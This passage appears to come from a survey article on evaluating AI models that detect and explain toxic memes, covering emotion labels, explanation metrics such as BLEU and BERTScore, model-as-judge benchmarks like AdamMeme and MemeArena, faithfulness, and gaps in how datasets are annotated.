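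An earlier step in building M-QUEST suggests that emotion may rarely be the main reason a meme is toxic. The VLM had to choose an element directly involved in the meme's toxicity and write a question about it. The 51 questions that judges accepted covered text, visual elements, scenes, background knowledge and intent, but not emotion. This is weak evidence because the VLM chose the elements, and a person might have chosen differently.

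### A citation that does not fit

In their introduction, De Giorgis and colleagues cite *Multimodal Deep Learning with Discriminant Descriptors for Offensive Memes Detection* (Alzu'bi, Bani Younis and colleagues, 2023) as an example of a benchmark that evaluates toxicity in relation to emotion. But the paper has no mark for emotion in De Giorgis and colleagues' comparison table.

The table describes the paper more accurately. Alzu'bi and colleagues mainly estimate how offensive a meme is. Existing collections had too many memes in the dominant classes, so they merged two public datasets into a more balanced one, Meme-Merge. Their system combines an image model with a language model, which in one version was trained on hate speech. It reached an F1 of 0.71 on Meme-Merge and 0.73 on the original data. They also report results on metaphor, sentiment and intention. Sentiment is the closest of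 these to emotion, but it is a side task. The paper may have been cited because its abstract describes detecting offensive content as a task within "meme and emotion analysis".

The mistake matters to readers who follow the citation to learn how well models connect emotion with toxicity. A score for the severity of an offence gives a more precise verdict but does not explain it.

### Does emotion help detect toxicity?

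It seems plausible that a model would detect toxic memes better if it also learned about emotion. Researchers have tested this with *multitask training*, in which one network learns several tasks at once. The network turns a meme into an internal representation, and separate output layers use it to predict toxicity and emotion. Training then reduces a combined error such as

$$L = L_{\text{toxicity}} + \lambda L_{\text{emotion}}$$

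where $\lambda$ sets how much the emotion task counts. To measure the benefit, researchers run an ablation that leaves out the emotion task.

*A Multitask Framework for Sentiment, Emotion and Sarcasm aware Cyberbullying Detection* (Maity, Jha and colleagues, 2022) adds sentiment, emotion and sarcasm labels to cyberbullying detection on MultiBully, a set of memes in mixed languages that MultiBully-Ex later extended with explanations. A gain from the full system would not show how much emotion contributed, because sarcasm alone might be responsible. The EmoffMeme team trained a CLIP-based network to detect a meme's offensiveness, type of offensiveness and emotion together, and found that including emotion improved offensiveness detection.

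A reported gain means little unless it is larger than chance would produce. Suppose two systems answer the same $n$ test memes, $b$ memes are right only with emotion training, and $c$ only without it. The gain in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$. If the two systems are really equally good, this difference has a standard error of about

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Memotion 1 has 1,879 test memes. If exactly one of the two systems is right on a fifth of them, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about one percentage point, so a gain of less than two points could easily be luck. With 1,000 test memes, that threshold would be nearly three points. Retraining a network from a different random starting point can also change its score, so a convincing comparison needs several training runs of each version.

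Even a large, reliable gain would not show that the model uses emotion as a reason, because the gain could come from a correlation between the labels. In Memotion, a rule that calls every sarcastic meme offensive and every other meme harmless would match 74% of the offensiveness labels, compared with 64% for calling every meme offensive. The rule does not take into account what a meme says or whom it attacks. A network that learns sarcasm and offensiveness together can use the same correlation, including any part of it that comes from annotators' habits.

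Extra labels can also help a network more generally. Learning to predict emotion may make it use faces or the caption's tone, or may keep it from memorising the training memes. The emotion output can still be wrong when the toxicity output is right, because neither has to be based on the other. A network might label the popcorn meme both "joy" and "offensive", and nothing in its design would flag the mismatch.

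Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by shuffling the emotion labels among the training memes. If the gain remained, it could not come from information about emotion. To test whether a trained model relies on the emotion an author expresses, they could rewrite a caption so that contempt becomes sympathy, keep the target group and picture the same, and check whether the model's toxicity prediction changes. They would also need a control caption that changes the wording just as much but keeps the contempt, since the model might react to the new words rather than the change in emotion.

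## How can a written explanation be scored?

Targets, roles and emotions are labels, so a program can count how many match the reference answers. Explanations are harder to score because two good explanations of the same meme may have no words in common, and one wrong word can ruin an otherwise perfect explanation. Researchers therefore compare explanations with ones that people wrote, use another model to judge them, or have people rate them.

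### Reasons written by people

*Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes* (Hee, Chong and Lee, 2023) introduced HatReD, a dataset of 3,304 written reasons why 3,228 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset are hateful. Four native English speakers wrote the reasons. They knew which protected category each meme attacked and the type of attack, and a Google image service suggested names for what the picture showed. One meme puts a joke about the smell of gas over a picture of Anne Frank. An annotator who didn't recognise her might miss that the joke is about the murder of Jews in the Holocaust.

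Every reason follows one of two patterns. The first has a verb, the target and what the meme implies about the target, for example that the meme dehumanises women as only good for washing dishes. The second starts with "use of derogatory terms against", then gives the target and the implication. The average reason is about 14 words long.

HatReD's annotators rated one another's reasons for 1,200 memes and gave them an average of 4.81 out of 5 for relevance, or how accurately a reason reflects the implied hate. When evaluators later rated human and model reasons in mixed order, the human ones averaged 4.35. These are good reference answers, but they cover only hateful memes, so HatReD can't show whether a model would also invent a reason to condemn a harmless meme.

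The explanations in MultiBully-Ex are marks added to the MultiBully memes to show which words and visual elements reveal an intent to bully, according to *Who's Laughing Now?* (2025), a survey of humour research. *HCIG* (2026) notes that MultiBully's makers collected the memes from Twitter and Reddit. A program can use the Jaccard index to compare the words a model marks with those a person marked.

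Marks avoid the problem of wording, but they don't show how the marked parts relate to each other. A meme that calls immigrants lazy and a meme that mocks people who say so could both have "immigrants" and "lazy" marked.

*MemeIntel* (2025) introduced a third dataset, MemeXplain, with explanations for hateful memes in English and propagandistic memes in Arabic. In October 2025, *ExPO-HM* still described HatReD as the only open dataset with human-written reasons why memes are hateful. ExHVV also has human-written explanations, but they concern entity roles.

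### Counting shared words

The cheapest way to score a written explanation is to measure its overlap with a reference. Suppose the reference is "the meme mocks immigrants as lazy", and two models answer:

- "the meme mocks pensioners as lazy"
- "it suggests that newcomers avoid work"

The first answer names the wrong target, and the second is a sound paraphrase.

**BLEU**, a metric from machine translation, counts how many of the answer's word sequences also occur in the reference. Let $p_n$ be the share of the answer's $n$-word sequences that match. Then

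$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N\right)^{1/N}$$

where $BP$ is a penalty that lowers the score of answers shorter than the reference. Both answers here have six words, like the reference, so $BP$ is 1. In the pensioners answer, five of six single words match, three of five pairs, and one of four triples. With $N = 3$, its BLEU is

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6} \times \tfrac{3}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/3} = 0.5$$

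BLEU usually goes up to four-word sequences. None of those match here, so the score would be 0 without a correction for short texts.

**ROUGE-L** comes from research on summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. For the pensioners answer, this is "the meme mocks … as lazy". These five words make up 5/6 of the answer (precision) and 5/6 of the reference (recall), so the F1 score is 0.83.

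| Answer | Words shared | BLEU ($N=3$) | ROUGE-L | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the meme mocks pensioners as lazy" | 5 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.83 | No |
| "it suggests that newcomers avoid work" | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Both metrics prefer the wrong answer.

**BERTScore** tries to reward similar meaning. A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. The metric then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. For a reference $r$ and an answer $a$, recall is

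$$R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i \in r}\max_{j \in a}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

where $v_i$ is the vector of word $i$, $|r|$ is the number of words in the reference, and the cosine is highest for vectors that point in the same direction. Precision $P$ is the same average over the words of the answer, and the final score is $2PR/(P+R)$.

BERTScore can give "newcomers" credit for resembling "immigrants". But it may also give "pensioners" some credit, since that word also names a group of people and appears in the same place in the sentence. The other five words match almost perfectly. Averaging over words gives the target about as much weight as "the", although naming the wrong target makes the whole explanation wrong. Multiple-choice questions and records with a separate field for the target avoid this problem.

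### Overlap scores and human ratings

Hee and colleagues trained six systems to write reasons in the style of HatReD. Most of the systems join two existing models, one that reads the input and one that writes the reason. The researchers tested the systems on 246 memes, reported all three overlap metrics, and had people rate the relevance of the reasons from 1 to 5.

| System | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Human rating |
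|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (text only) | 0.190 | 0.392 | 0.479 | 3.11 |
| VisualBERT and RoBERTa | 0.179 | 0.391 | 0.474 | 2.93 |
| RoBERTa and RoBERTa (text only) | 0.177 | 0.389 | 0.480 | 2.72 |
| RoBERTa and GPT-2 (text only) | 0.068 | 0.222 | 0.218 | 2.68 |
| VL-T5 | 0.180 | 0.378 | 0.446 | 2.60 |
| VisualBERT and GPT-2 | 0.065 | 0.219 | 0.219 | 2.28 |

T5 has both the highest BLEU and the highest human rating, but the metrics are a poor guide to the mid-ranked systems. The two text-only systems that use RoBERTa as their encoder have almost the same human rating, although one has more than twice the BLEU of the other. VL-T5 has the second-highest BLEU but the second-lowest human rating. HatReD's fixed patterns may contribute to this mismatch, because a system can raise its overlap score by learning stock phrases.

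One of the test memes is a real example of the pensioners problem. Its caption is about the face of terrorism in the United States, and its picture shows an older white man. T5 received only an automatic description of the picture, which mentioned "a senior man", and generated the explanation that the meme "vilifies the muslim by suggesting that they are terrorists". When Hee and colleagues added the word "white" to the description, T5 generated the same sentence with "white" in place of "muslim". Eight of the nine words are the same in both sentences, but only the second names the right target.

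The systems also did much worse on unfamiliar memes. T5's relevance rating averaged 1.85 on 50 misogynous memes from MAMI. All six systems are small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of what VLMs can do in late 2026. The mismatch between overlap scores and human ratings is a more lasting result.

### Asking another model to judge

A model judge scores an explanation according to written instructions. It can recognise that "newcomers avoid work" means much the same as "immigrants are lazy". It costs much less than a panel of people, but the score also depends on the judge.

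In *ExPO-HM*, GPT-4o mini compared models' explanations with the human-written reasons in HatReD and scored them from 0 to 10. Four other models then scored the same explanations. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B as released, after ordinary reinforcement learning, and after the paper's own training method.

| Scored by | As released | Ordinary reinforcement learning | ExPO-HM training |
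|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.0 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.2 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| BERTScore (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The judges all rank the three versions in the same order, but their scores for the same explanations differ by up to two points. A score of 5 is therefore good from one judge and mediocre from another, so scores from papers that use different judges are not comparable.

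The judge also saw the model's verdict. A reworded version of the instructions limited an explanation to 2 points if the model had wrongly called the meme harmless. Every meme in HatReD is hateful, so a model that called more memes hateful could score higher without explaining them any better.

Three people also rated each explanation from two of the systems. They judged that the verdict followed logically from the explanation in 96% of cases after ordinary reinforcement learning and in 100% after ExPO-HM training. But their average ratings for how well the explanations helped them understand the verdict were only 1.6 and 2.2 out of 4, respectively.

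### AdamMeme: one model in every role

In Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdamMeme*, GPT-4o runs almost the whole test:

1. It sorts 5,000 memes from Harm-C, Harm-P, Hateful Memes and MAMI into types of harm and discards those it considers harmless. The test uses 1,577 of the rest.
2. It writes three analyses of each meme, then picks or writes a final one as the reference.
3. It compares the tested model's analysis with the reference and gives a score from 1 to 10. A score below 4 counts as a failure.
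4. It rewrites the text of some memes to make the harm less obvious, and tests the model again.

The fourth step adapts the test to each model's weaknesses. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed on 18.4% of the original memes and on 20.6% of the original and rewritten memes combined. Because each model is tested on a slightly different set of memes, a small gap between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

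GPT-4o was also one of the eleven models tested, and it had the lowest failure rate, at 2.2%. The next-best model, Step-1o, failed on 5.0% and the weakest, Qwen-VL-Chat, on 54.1%. GPT-4o may really have been the best, but it also had the advantage of a reference and a judge that shared its knowledge and habits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some such bias is unavoidable.

Three people also scored 616 of the answers. Their average score was 6.18, close to GPT-4o's 6.20, but they marked 20% of the answers as failures, compared with GPT-4o's 24%. Agreement was 0.57 on the scores and 0.74 on which answers had failed. The check is weakened by the human scorers' use of GPT-4o's reference answers, since a reference that misread a meme could skew both sets of scores. However, people rated the references separately and gave them 2.92 out of 3 for soundness.

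The failure rate can also miss serious errors. One meme shows a creature like Bigfoot insisting that it is not Michelle Obama. In the reference explanation, the meme dehumanises a Black woman by comparing her to an ape-like creature. LLaVA-v1.6-34B instead wrote that the meme plays on the claim that she is a man in disguise. GPT-4o called this a misinterpretation but gave it 5 points, so it didn't count as a failure. GPT-4o had been instructed to give at most 4 points to an answer with a factual error, but even a 4 would have passed.

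### MemeArena: judges that also compete

The same team replaced the single judge with a panel in *MemeArena* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which ranks 15 models on how well they explain 750 harmful memes. For each meme, GPT-4o invents three viewers, ranging from someone who knows the subject well to someone who came across the meme by chance, and writes a task for each. For example, a model might have to explain the meme's risks to a specialist in eating disorders. The models give background knowledge first, then their reasoning.

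Four of the 15 models form the panel: GPT-4o, Gemini 2, Step-1o and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They first merge the models' analyses into a shared guideline for each meme. They then compare pairs of answers with the guideline on five criteria:

- **Instruction following**: whether the answer addresses the task.
- **Redundancy**: whether the background includes unnecessary material.
- **Correctness**: whether the background is factually right.
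- **Relevance**: whether the reasoning builds on the background and stays on the harm.
- **Accuracy**: whether the reasoning is sound.

The panel's votes on about 6,000 pairs determine each model's rating $R$. Under the rating formula, which comes from chess, the probability that model $a$ beats model $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

Gemini 2 came first with a rating of 1,448 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B second with 1,308. By the rating formula, Gemini 2 should beat Qwen in about 69% of their comparisons.

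Members of the judging panel took the top two places. The other two members, GPT-4o and Step-1o, finished sixth and eighth, which suggests that a judge's vote for itself doesn't fully determine its rank. As precautions, Chen and colleagues chose judges from different model families, put the answers in random order, and never let a judge merge its own analysis into the guideline. However, they describe no rule that stops a judge from voting on its own answers in the final comparisons.

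In Chen and colleagues' experiments, when each judge used its own analysis as the reference, Qwen2.5-VL-32B moved itself up the ranking and Gemini 2 down. With the shared guideline, the agreement between Qwen's ranking and the panel's joint ranking rose from 0.68 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. This score measures only whether the judges agree with one another, though Chen and colleagues treat the rise as a reduction in bias. If all four judges gave higher scores to long, confident answers, they could agree perfectly and still be wrong.

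The comparison with human experts is more informative, and it shows modest agreement. On 50 pairs of answers, the panel made the same choice as the experts 68% of the time. Picking at random would match about half the time if there were no ties. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 79%. GPT-4o alone matched the experts 72% of the time, so there is no sign that the panel was better than its best member.

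GPT-4o gave the most accurate verdicts of the 15 models on all three source datasets, with 75.0% on Hateful Memes, even though it came sixth for explanations. Giving verdicts and explaining them may be separate abilities. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4o might have seen the verdict labels in training. Another possibility is that the panel preferred a different style of answer.

A model can also score well on the test by finding too much harm, because every task is written as if the meme has risks to explain. In one apparently mild joke, Barack Obama endorses Joe Biden, who replies "Thanks, Denzel". GPT-4o's task describes a mix-up between Biden and the actor Denzel Washington and calls for an explanation of how it could spread misinformation about endorsements. On a plain reading, Biden has mistaken Obama for Washington, and any offence comes from confusing two Black men. To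 explain the joke correctly, a model would have to contradict its instructions.

### Explaining a meaning that is not there

Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) did include memes with nothing to explain. In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, they asked eight open VLMs whether each meme contained figurative meaning, such as irony, metaphor or exaggeration, and had them justify each answer. This does not test toxicity, but a model that finds irony where there is none may well make the same mistake with insults.

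One of their datasets, FigMemes, has labels for six types of figurative meaning, and 495 of its test memes have none of these types. The largest model from each of three families nearly always assigned at least one type to these memes, and usually one to three. Across the whole test set, Qwen2.5-VL-72B found 82% of the correct labels, but only 28% of the labels it assigned were correct.

The meme format itself seems to encourage models to assign too many figurative labels. Models given only the text or only the picture assigned fewer labels and were better at recognising memes with no figurative meaning. However, some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings, since the FigMemes annotators agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa 0.42).

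Two people, one of them the paper's first author, rated the models' explanations for 90 memes on seven criteria. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. The explanations usually covered the meme's text but were worse at describing the picture. Most models were rated lowest on correctness, which is whether the explanation conveys what the person posting the meme intended. The explanations were also better at matching their label than at supporting it with evidence. For example, an explanation might describe a meme as sarcastic without identifying the target of the sarcasm.

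Two memes show that a model's label is a poor guide to its explanation. "Success Kid" is a picture of a determined-looking baby, here with a caption about planning like a boss. Gemma-3-12B called this encouraging meme sarcastic and justified the label by contrasting the baby's face with the chaos of real planning. The other meme shows water spilling away before it reaches a glass, as a metaphor for failing to take in information. All eight models correctly labelled it a metaphor, which would earn full marks on a test that scored only labels. But they missed the spill and described the meme as being about absorbing information, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning.

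Zhou and colleagues also found good explanations for labels that didn't match the reference. Both raters approved of Gemma-3-27B's reasons for calling one meme sarcastic, although the dataset labelled it "not sarcastic". A scorer that automatically rejects any explanation whose label doesn't match the reference will sometimes reject a sensible reading.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

All the methods so far measure whether an explanation is *plausible*, meaning that it gives a reader a convincing account of the meme. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the model's verdict. Zhou and colleagues use "faithfulness" differently, to mean that the meme supports everything in the explanation.

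A model might call the 9/11 and Pride meme hateful only because its sarcastic caption contains the word "gay", but write that the meme ranks homosexuality as worse than a mass killing. That explanation is plausible and true of the meme, but it isn't faithful to the model's reason for calling the meme hateful.

To find out whether a model's answer depends on the reason it gives, a researcher has to change the meme, as in the test for emotion, because reading the explanation can't reveal this. Here, the researcher would remove the comparison with 9/11 but keep "gay" and the sarcastic tone. A model that still answers "hateful" and still gives the comparison as its reason has failed the test. If the model changes its answer, the researcher still needs a control edit that changes something the explanation doesn't mention.

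HatReD, AdamMeme and MemeArena include no such test. That is fine for a moderator who checks the explanation against the meme and mainly needs it to be correct. Faithfulness matters more for predicting what the model will do next, because a model that reacts to the word "gay" will also flag posters for a Pride parade, whatever reasons it gives.

The order of the output also matters, because an explanation can influence the verdict only if the model writes it first. Even then, the verdict may not depend on the explanation.

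*ExPO-HM* measures how decided a model is after it has written its explanation. For a meme $x$, an explanation $e$ and possible verdicts $d$, it calculates the entropy

$$H(d \mid e, x) = -\sum_{d} p(d \mid e, x)\,\log p(d \mid e, x)$$

which is 0 when the model is certain of its verdict and highest when both verdicts are equally likely. Across 60 training runs, lower entropy went with higher scores from the model judge (a correlation of −0.78), so the paper uses it as a stand-in for the quality of the reasoning.

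This measure does not test faithfulness, because the model sees the meme as well as the explanation and may be certain because of the meme alone. Low entropy also does not show that the explanation is correct. After ExPO-HM training, the average entropy was 0.019 for correct verdicts and 0.048 for wrong ones. Even an entropy of 0.048 corresponds to roughly 99% confidence, so the model was usually almost certain when it was wrong. A more revealing test would be to give the model an explanation of a different meme. If its verdict stayed the same, the explanation probably had little effect on the verdict.

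### Does explaining first improve the verdict?

Xu and colleagues found that training models to explain and give a verdict at once made their verdicts worse, even though explaining first should help a model work out the target and the implied claim before deciding. *ExPO-HM* reports a similar problem and a way around it. The table shows macro-F1 for the verdicts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Training and output | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
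|---|---|---|---|
| As released, verdict only | 59.8% | 63.4% | 65.2% |
| As released, explanation first | 65.9% | 63.9% | 59.4% |
| Trained on labels, verdict only | 75.0% | 78.1% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, explanation first | 74.5% | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| ExPO-HM training, explanation first | 81.1% | 82.3% | 78.7% |

Without training, having the model explain a meme before giving its verdict helped on Hateful Memes, made almost no difference on MAMI and hurt on PrideMM. Ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly worse than training on labels alone. In this method, the model writes several explanations and verdicts for each meme, and training favours the ones with correct verdicts. A yes-or-no reward gives the model little guidance about its reasons, since it can reach the right verdict after a poor explanation.

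The ExPO-HM method makes three changes. It first trains the model on detailed labels, such as the type of attack, and on definitions based on the annotators' guidelines. Reinforcement learning then starts with those detailed labels and adds yes-or-no verdicts later. Finally, the reward depends on the entropy as well as the verdict, so the model gains more reward for being confidently right and loses some for being confidently wrong. On Hateful Memes, adding these changes one at a time raised macro-F1 from 74.5% to 75.8%, then 78.4%, then 81.1%.

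Training the model on the human-written reasons in HatReD did not raise the score of its explanations, which GPT-4o mini rated 5.0 out of 10 both before and after. Adding reinforcement learning raised the score to 5.7, compared with 6.2 for the version that had started from the definitions.

These results show that a model can explain first and still give good verdicts, but not that the explanations improved the verdicts. Every version in that series explains first, and the verdict-only model in the table had neither the definitions nor the reinforcement learning. A fair comparison would need a model with the same training that answers directly. The best earlier verdict-only system, RA-HMD, reached 80.2% on Hateful Memes with the same base model, a gap of about nine memes in a test of 1,000.

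*Can Thinking Models Think to Detect Hateful Memes?* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) also uses reinforcement learning, but with "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. It reports improvements of about 1% in accuracy and F1 and about 3% in explanation quality. On a test of 1,000 memes, an accuracy gain that small could easily be chance. The explanations could also improve while the verdicts barely change, if the model learns to describe a meme better without relying on that description to judge it.

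## Why do so few benchmarks connect toxicity to its features?

Most of the tests described so far score a model on a single task, such as labeling a meme as hateful, naming its target or picking its villain. De Giorgis and colleagues see a disconnect between theories of how memes carry meaning, which list many features, and benchmarks, which connect toxicity to only one or a few of them.

The fullest evidence comes from *‘Toxic’ memes* (Martinez Pandiani, Tjong Kim Sang and Ceolin, 2025), which reviews 158 papers published between 2019 and March 2024 and catalogues the 34 datasets those papers used. It lists some kind of detection as the main focus of 31 datasets, explanation as the focus of two (HatReD and MultiBully-Ex), and entity roles as the focus of one (HVVMemes). Together, the datasets have 25 kinds of label, including emotion and target (under which the survey counts entity roles),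 but not background knowledge.

De Giorgis and colleagues also use twelve features to compare earlier work, and their table has many gaps. They conclude that research on toxic memes has covered few features beyond the text and the picture. Three works appear in the table twice, so counting its rows would overstate how many works cover a feature.

Even when a dataset has labels for several features, researchers may not test how those features relate to the toxicity verdict. BanglaAbuseMeme, for example, has labels for abuse, target, sentiment, sarcasm and vulgarity. A researcher can report a separate score for each without learning whether the model understood why a meme was abusive. Harm-C has labels for harmfulness and type of target, but MOMENTA scores the two separately, so its classifier could call a harmful meme harmless and still get credit for identifying the target.

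Research on the features is also fragmented. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues point out that researchers have studied attack types, persuasion techniques and entity roles separately, although all three describe how a meme attacks. The label "slur" in one dataset may mean much the same as "name calling" in another.

### Built to train classifiers

One likely reason is that most of these datasets were meant for training classifiers. Park and colleagues write that researchers usually label a set of memes for one task, then train a model on those labels. They object that the field treats its tasks "as if they have nothing to do with each other". But the method suited the classifiers of 2020, which could only choose among fixed labels and could not explain their choices.

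The Hateful Memes dataset, which gives each meme a single yes-or-no label, was especially influential. About 45% of the papers in the survey are on hateful memes, and Martinez Pandiani and colleagues attribute this share to the dataset and its competition.

The limits of early models can't be the whole explanation, though. HatReD and ExHVV came out in 2023, and both got models much weaker than today's to write explanations. By January 2026, VLMs could easily write a paragraph about a meme. Yet *MemeLens* (Shahroor, Kmainasi and colleagues, 2026), which combined 38 datasets, still converted most of the tasks into yes-or-no decisions to make results comparable across datasets, which is a real advantage of simple labels.

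### One meme, three verdicts

Conflicting definitions are another obstacle. For example, a meme might show a heavily built female politician at a podium, with the caption "She promised to trim the fat. Still waiting." The table gives a verdict on this meme under each of three datasets' rules, based on a plain reading of those rules.

| Dataset | Relevant rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | An attack must rest on a protected characteristic, and weight is not one | Probably not hateful |
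| MAMI | "Shaming" includes insulting women for their bodies | Misogynous |
| Harm-P | Harm includes defamation and emotional disturbance | Partially harmful |

The correct explanation changes with the verdict. MAMI's rules require it to mention that the meme shames a woman for her body. Harm-P's rules require it to mention only that the meme humiliates a particular person, not that she is a woman. Under the Hateful Memes rules, there is probably no hate to explain. A benchmark therefore can't safely take its verdicts from one dataset and its explanations from another.

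Researchers also use terms for toxicity inconsistently. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues found that some authors use "abusive" to mean "offensive" and others use it to mean "harmful", while one paper on "derogatory" memes never defines the term. They propose a common taxonomy in which misogynous memes are a subtype of hateful ones. The politician meme doesn't fit this taxonomy, because it is misogynous by MAMI's rules but probably not hateful by those of Hateful Memes. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues acknowledge that a strict taxonomy can't capture every overlap, and add a diagram of overlapping categories.

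*STEMTOX* (Swain, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter labelling scheme. Its dataset, ToxicTags, contains 6,300 memes from the website Imgflip. Annotators first labelled each meme as toxic or normal, then assigned every toxic meme to exactly one class: hateful, dangerous or offensive. "Dangerous" means the meme may increase the risk of violence against someone. Choosing a single class resembles the reporting forms on platforms such as YouTube, but it loses information when a meme both demeans a group and encourages violence against it.

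Conflicting definitions make it hard to merge older datasets, but a new dataset can label verdicts and features together under one set of rules. PrideMM does this for hate, target, stance and humour. Conflicting definitions therefore don't explain why so few new datasets have both kinds of label.

### Do people agree less about reasons?

A benchmark also needs reference answers that people accept, and annotators tend to agree less when labels require more interpretation. In AHA-Memes, kappa was 0.91 for the verdict and 0.75 for the type of attack. In IRON-Meme, it was 0.694 for identity and 0.509 for role. HVVMemes annotators working independently rarely agreed on a victim.

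Written annotations show the same pattern. The table shows how often MemeInterpret's editors changed the first annotators' text and how often they disagreed with its content.

| Annotation | Changed | Disagreed with content |
|---|---|---|
| Description combining picture and text | 24% | 6% |
| Background knowledge | 38% | 19% |
| Statement of what the meme means | 45% | 31% |

The editors disputed a meme's meaning about five times as often as its description, and an explanation of toxicity depends most on the meaning.

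Annotators can agree more on detailed labels than on whether a meme is toxic. In ToxicTags, Fleiss' kappa was 0.753 for toxic or normal and 0.793 for the three detailed classes. Swain and colleagues attribute this to their trial rounds and two-stage process. The annotators also had to follow strict definitions regardless of their own beliefs, and the second stage excluded memes judged normal. HarMeme's annotators likewise agreed more on the type of target than on harmfulness.

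People can evidently agree on detailed labels when the options are few and clearly defined, so low agreement is a better argument against open-ended questions than against labeling features in general. But when the rules are strict, high agreement may show only that annotators applied the same rule, not that they found the meme toxic for the same reason.

### Money, time and licences

Swain and colleagues blame the shortage of good datasets on the high cost of annotation and on platforms' limits on automated collection. For their own dataset, they spent about a month collecting 37,072 memes by hand, and only 6,300 remained after they removed duplicates.

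Twelve annotators then did the first stage, making three judgements per meme, or 18,900 in total and 1,575 per person. Each annotator received $40, so total pay was $480, or about 2.5 cents per judgement. Time was a tighter limit than money, because the team gave each annotator at most 50 memes a day to protect them from overexposure to toxic material. At that rate, the first stage needed at least 32 days of work per person.

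These figures suggest that simple feature labels need not be expensive. An annotator who has studied a meme to judge its toxicity can record its target without looking at another disturbing image. Adding these labels to an existing annotation task may therefore cost less than building a separate dataset for each feature.

Written reasons take more work. For MemeInterpret, four people wrote the annotations, five others edited them, and four of the editors then judged a sample. De Giorgis and colleagues tried to save labour by having a VLM write M-QUEST's questions, but human judges accepted the toxicity question and its answer for only 307 of 1,000 memes. They conclude that such questions still require substantial human effort, which limits dataset size.

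Image licences are a smaller problem. Because of Meta's licence for Hateful Memes, De Giorgis and colleagues published their questions without the images, so users have to download those separately. If the images became unavailable, the questions would lose most of their value. But the licence doesn't prevent researchers from publishing new labels for the same memes, and many have.

### Layers of labels on the same pictures

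Some memes already have many of the labels that a connected benchmark would need, but those labels are spread across several datasets. The table shows the kinds of labels that researchers have added to two collections, though not every meme has every label.

| Images | Labels | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 and US politics memes | Harmfulness and type of target | HarMeme and Harm-P |
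| | Specific targets (politics memes only) | Ext-Harm-P |
| | Entity roles | HVVMemes |
| | Written reasons for the roles | ExHVV |
| Hateful Memes | Verdict | Original dataset |
| | Protected category and type of attack | WOAH 5 |
| | Written reasons for hatefulness | HatReD |
| | Background knowledge and meaning | MemeInterpret |
| | Questions about toxicity and its features | M-QUEST |

Some Hateful Memes images also appear in Meme3W, a benchmark that scores verdicts and targets together.

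Researchers can join layers if the datasets keep the original image identifiers, as M-QUEST does. For example, the 9/11 and Pride meme is number 07853 in Hateful Memes. Researchers can use that number to find the meme's label in Hateful Memes and its questions in M-QUEST, and to check whether the other layers include it.

Park and colleagues joined three kinds of label in this way to make MemeInterpret. They chose memes from Hateful Memes because these already had verdicts, and many of the hateful ones had reasons from HatReD. They then added background knowledge and meaning for 6,810 memes, 42% of them hateful. They used the combined data to measure how much one kind of information helps with another task, such as how much background knowledge improves verdicts. The same data could show how often a model gets both the verdict and the reason right for the same meme.

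However, the datasets to be joined may have few memes in common. If M-QUEST's 307 memes were a random sample of the 10,000 in Hateful Memes, only about 209 of them would also be in MemeInterpret. Some datasets also lack harmless memes. HatReD covers only hateful ones, and Park and colleagues describe all the memes in ExHVV as harmful.

The labels may also describe different things. ExHVV's reasons explain a role rather than harm, so even if the same meme also had Harm-P's "partially harmful" label, someone would still have to judge whether the portrayal is what makes the meme harmful.

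### Pooling different memes

Another approach is to combine datasets that contain different memes. *GOAT-Bench* (2024) does this with over 6,000 memes. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues trace them to sources including Hateful Memes, MAMI, Harm-C, Harm-P and MultiOFF, a small set of offensive memes. In its five tasks, a model answers yes or no to whether a meme is hateful, misogynous, offensive, sarcastic or harmful.

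Four of the five tasks in *GOAT-Bench* require only a verdict. The fifth, sarcasm, is closer to a feature, but detecting it doesn't explain toxicity, since a sarcastic meme can be harmless or even defend the group it mentions. *GOAT-Bench* therefore tests a wide range of verdicts but barely tests the reasons for them.

Adding datasets with feature labels wouldn't be enough to solve this. Suppose a researcher pools one dataset labelled for hate with another labelled for emotion:

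| Meme | Hateful? | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| A, from the hate dataset | Yes | No label |
| B, from the emotion dataset | No label | Contempt |

The pool contains toxicity labels and feature labels, but no meme has both, so nobody can use the pool to check whether a model that correctly calls a meme hateful also recognises the contempt in it.

Average scores can't fill the gap. Suppose a model is right about hate on a share $a$ of memes and about emotion on a share $b$. Even if both scores applied to the same memes, the share $j$ on which it is right about both could be anywhere in the range

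$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; j \;\le\; \min(a,b)$$

If the model scores 80% on each task, it could be right about both on anywhere from 60% to 80% of memes. The actual uncertainty is greater, because a score on one dataset may not carry over to another.

### What MemeLens gains from pooling

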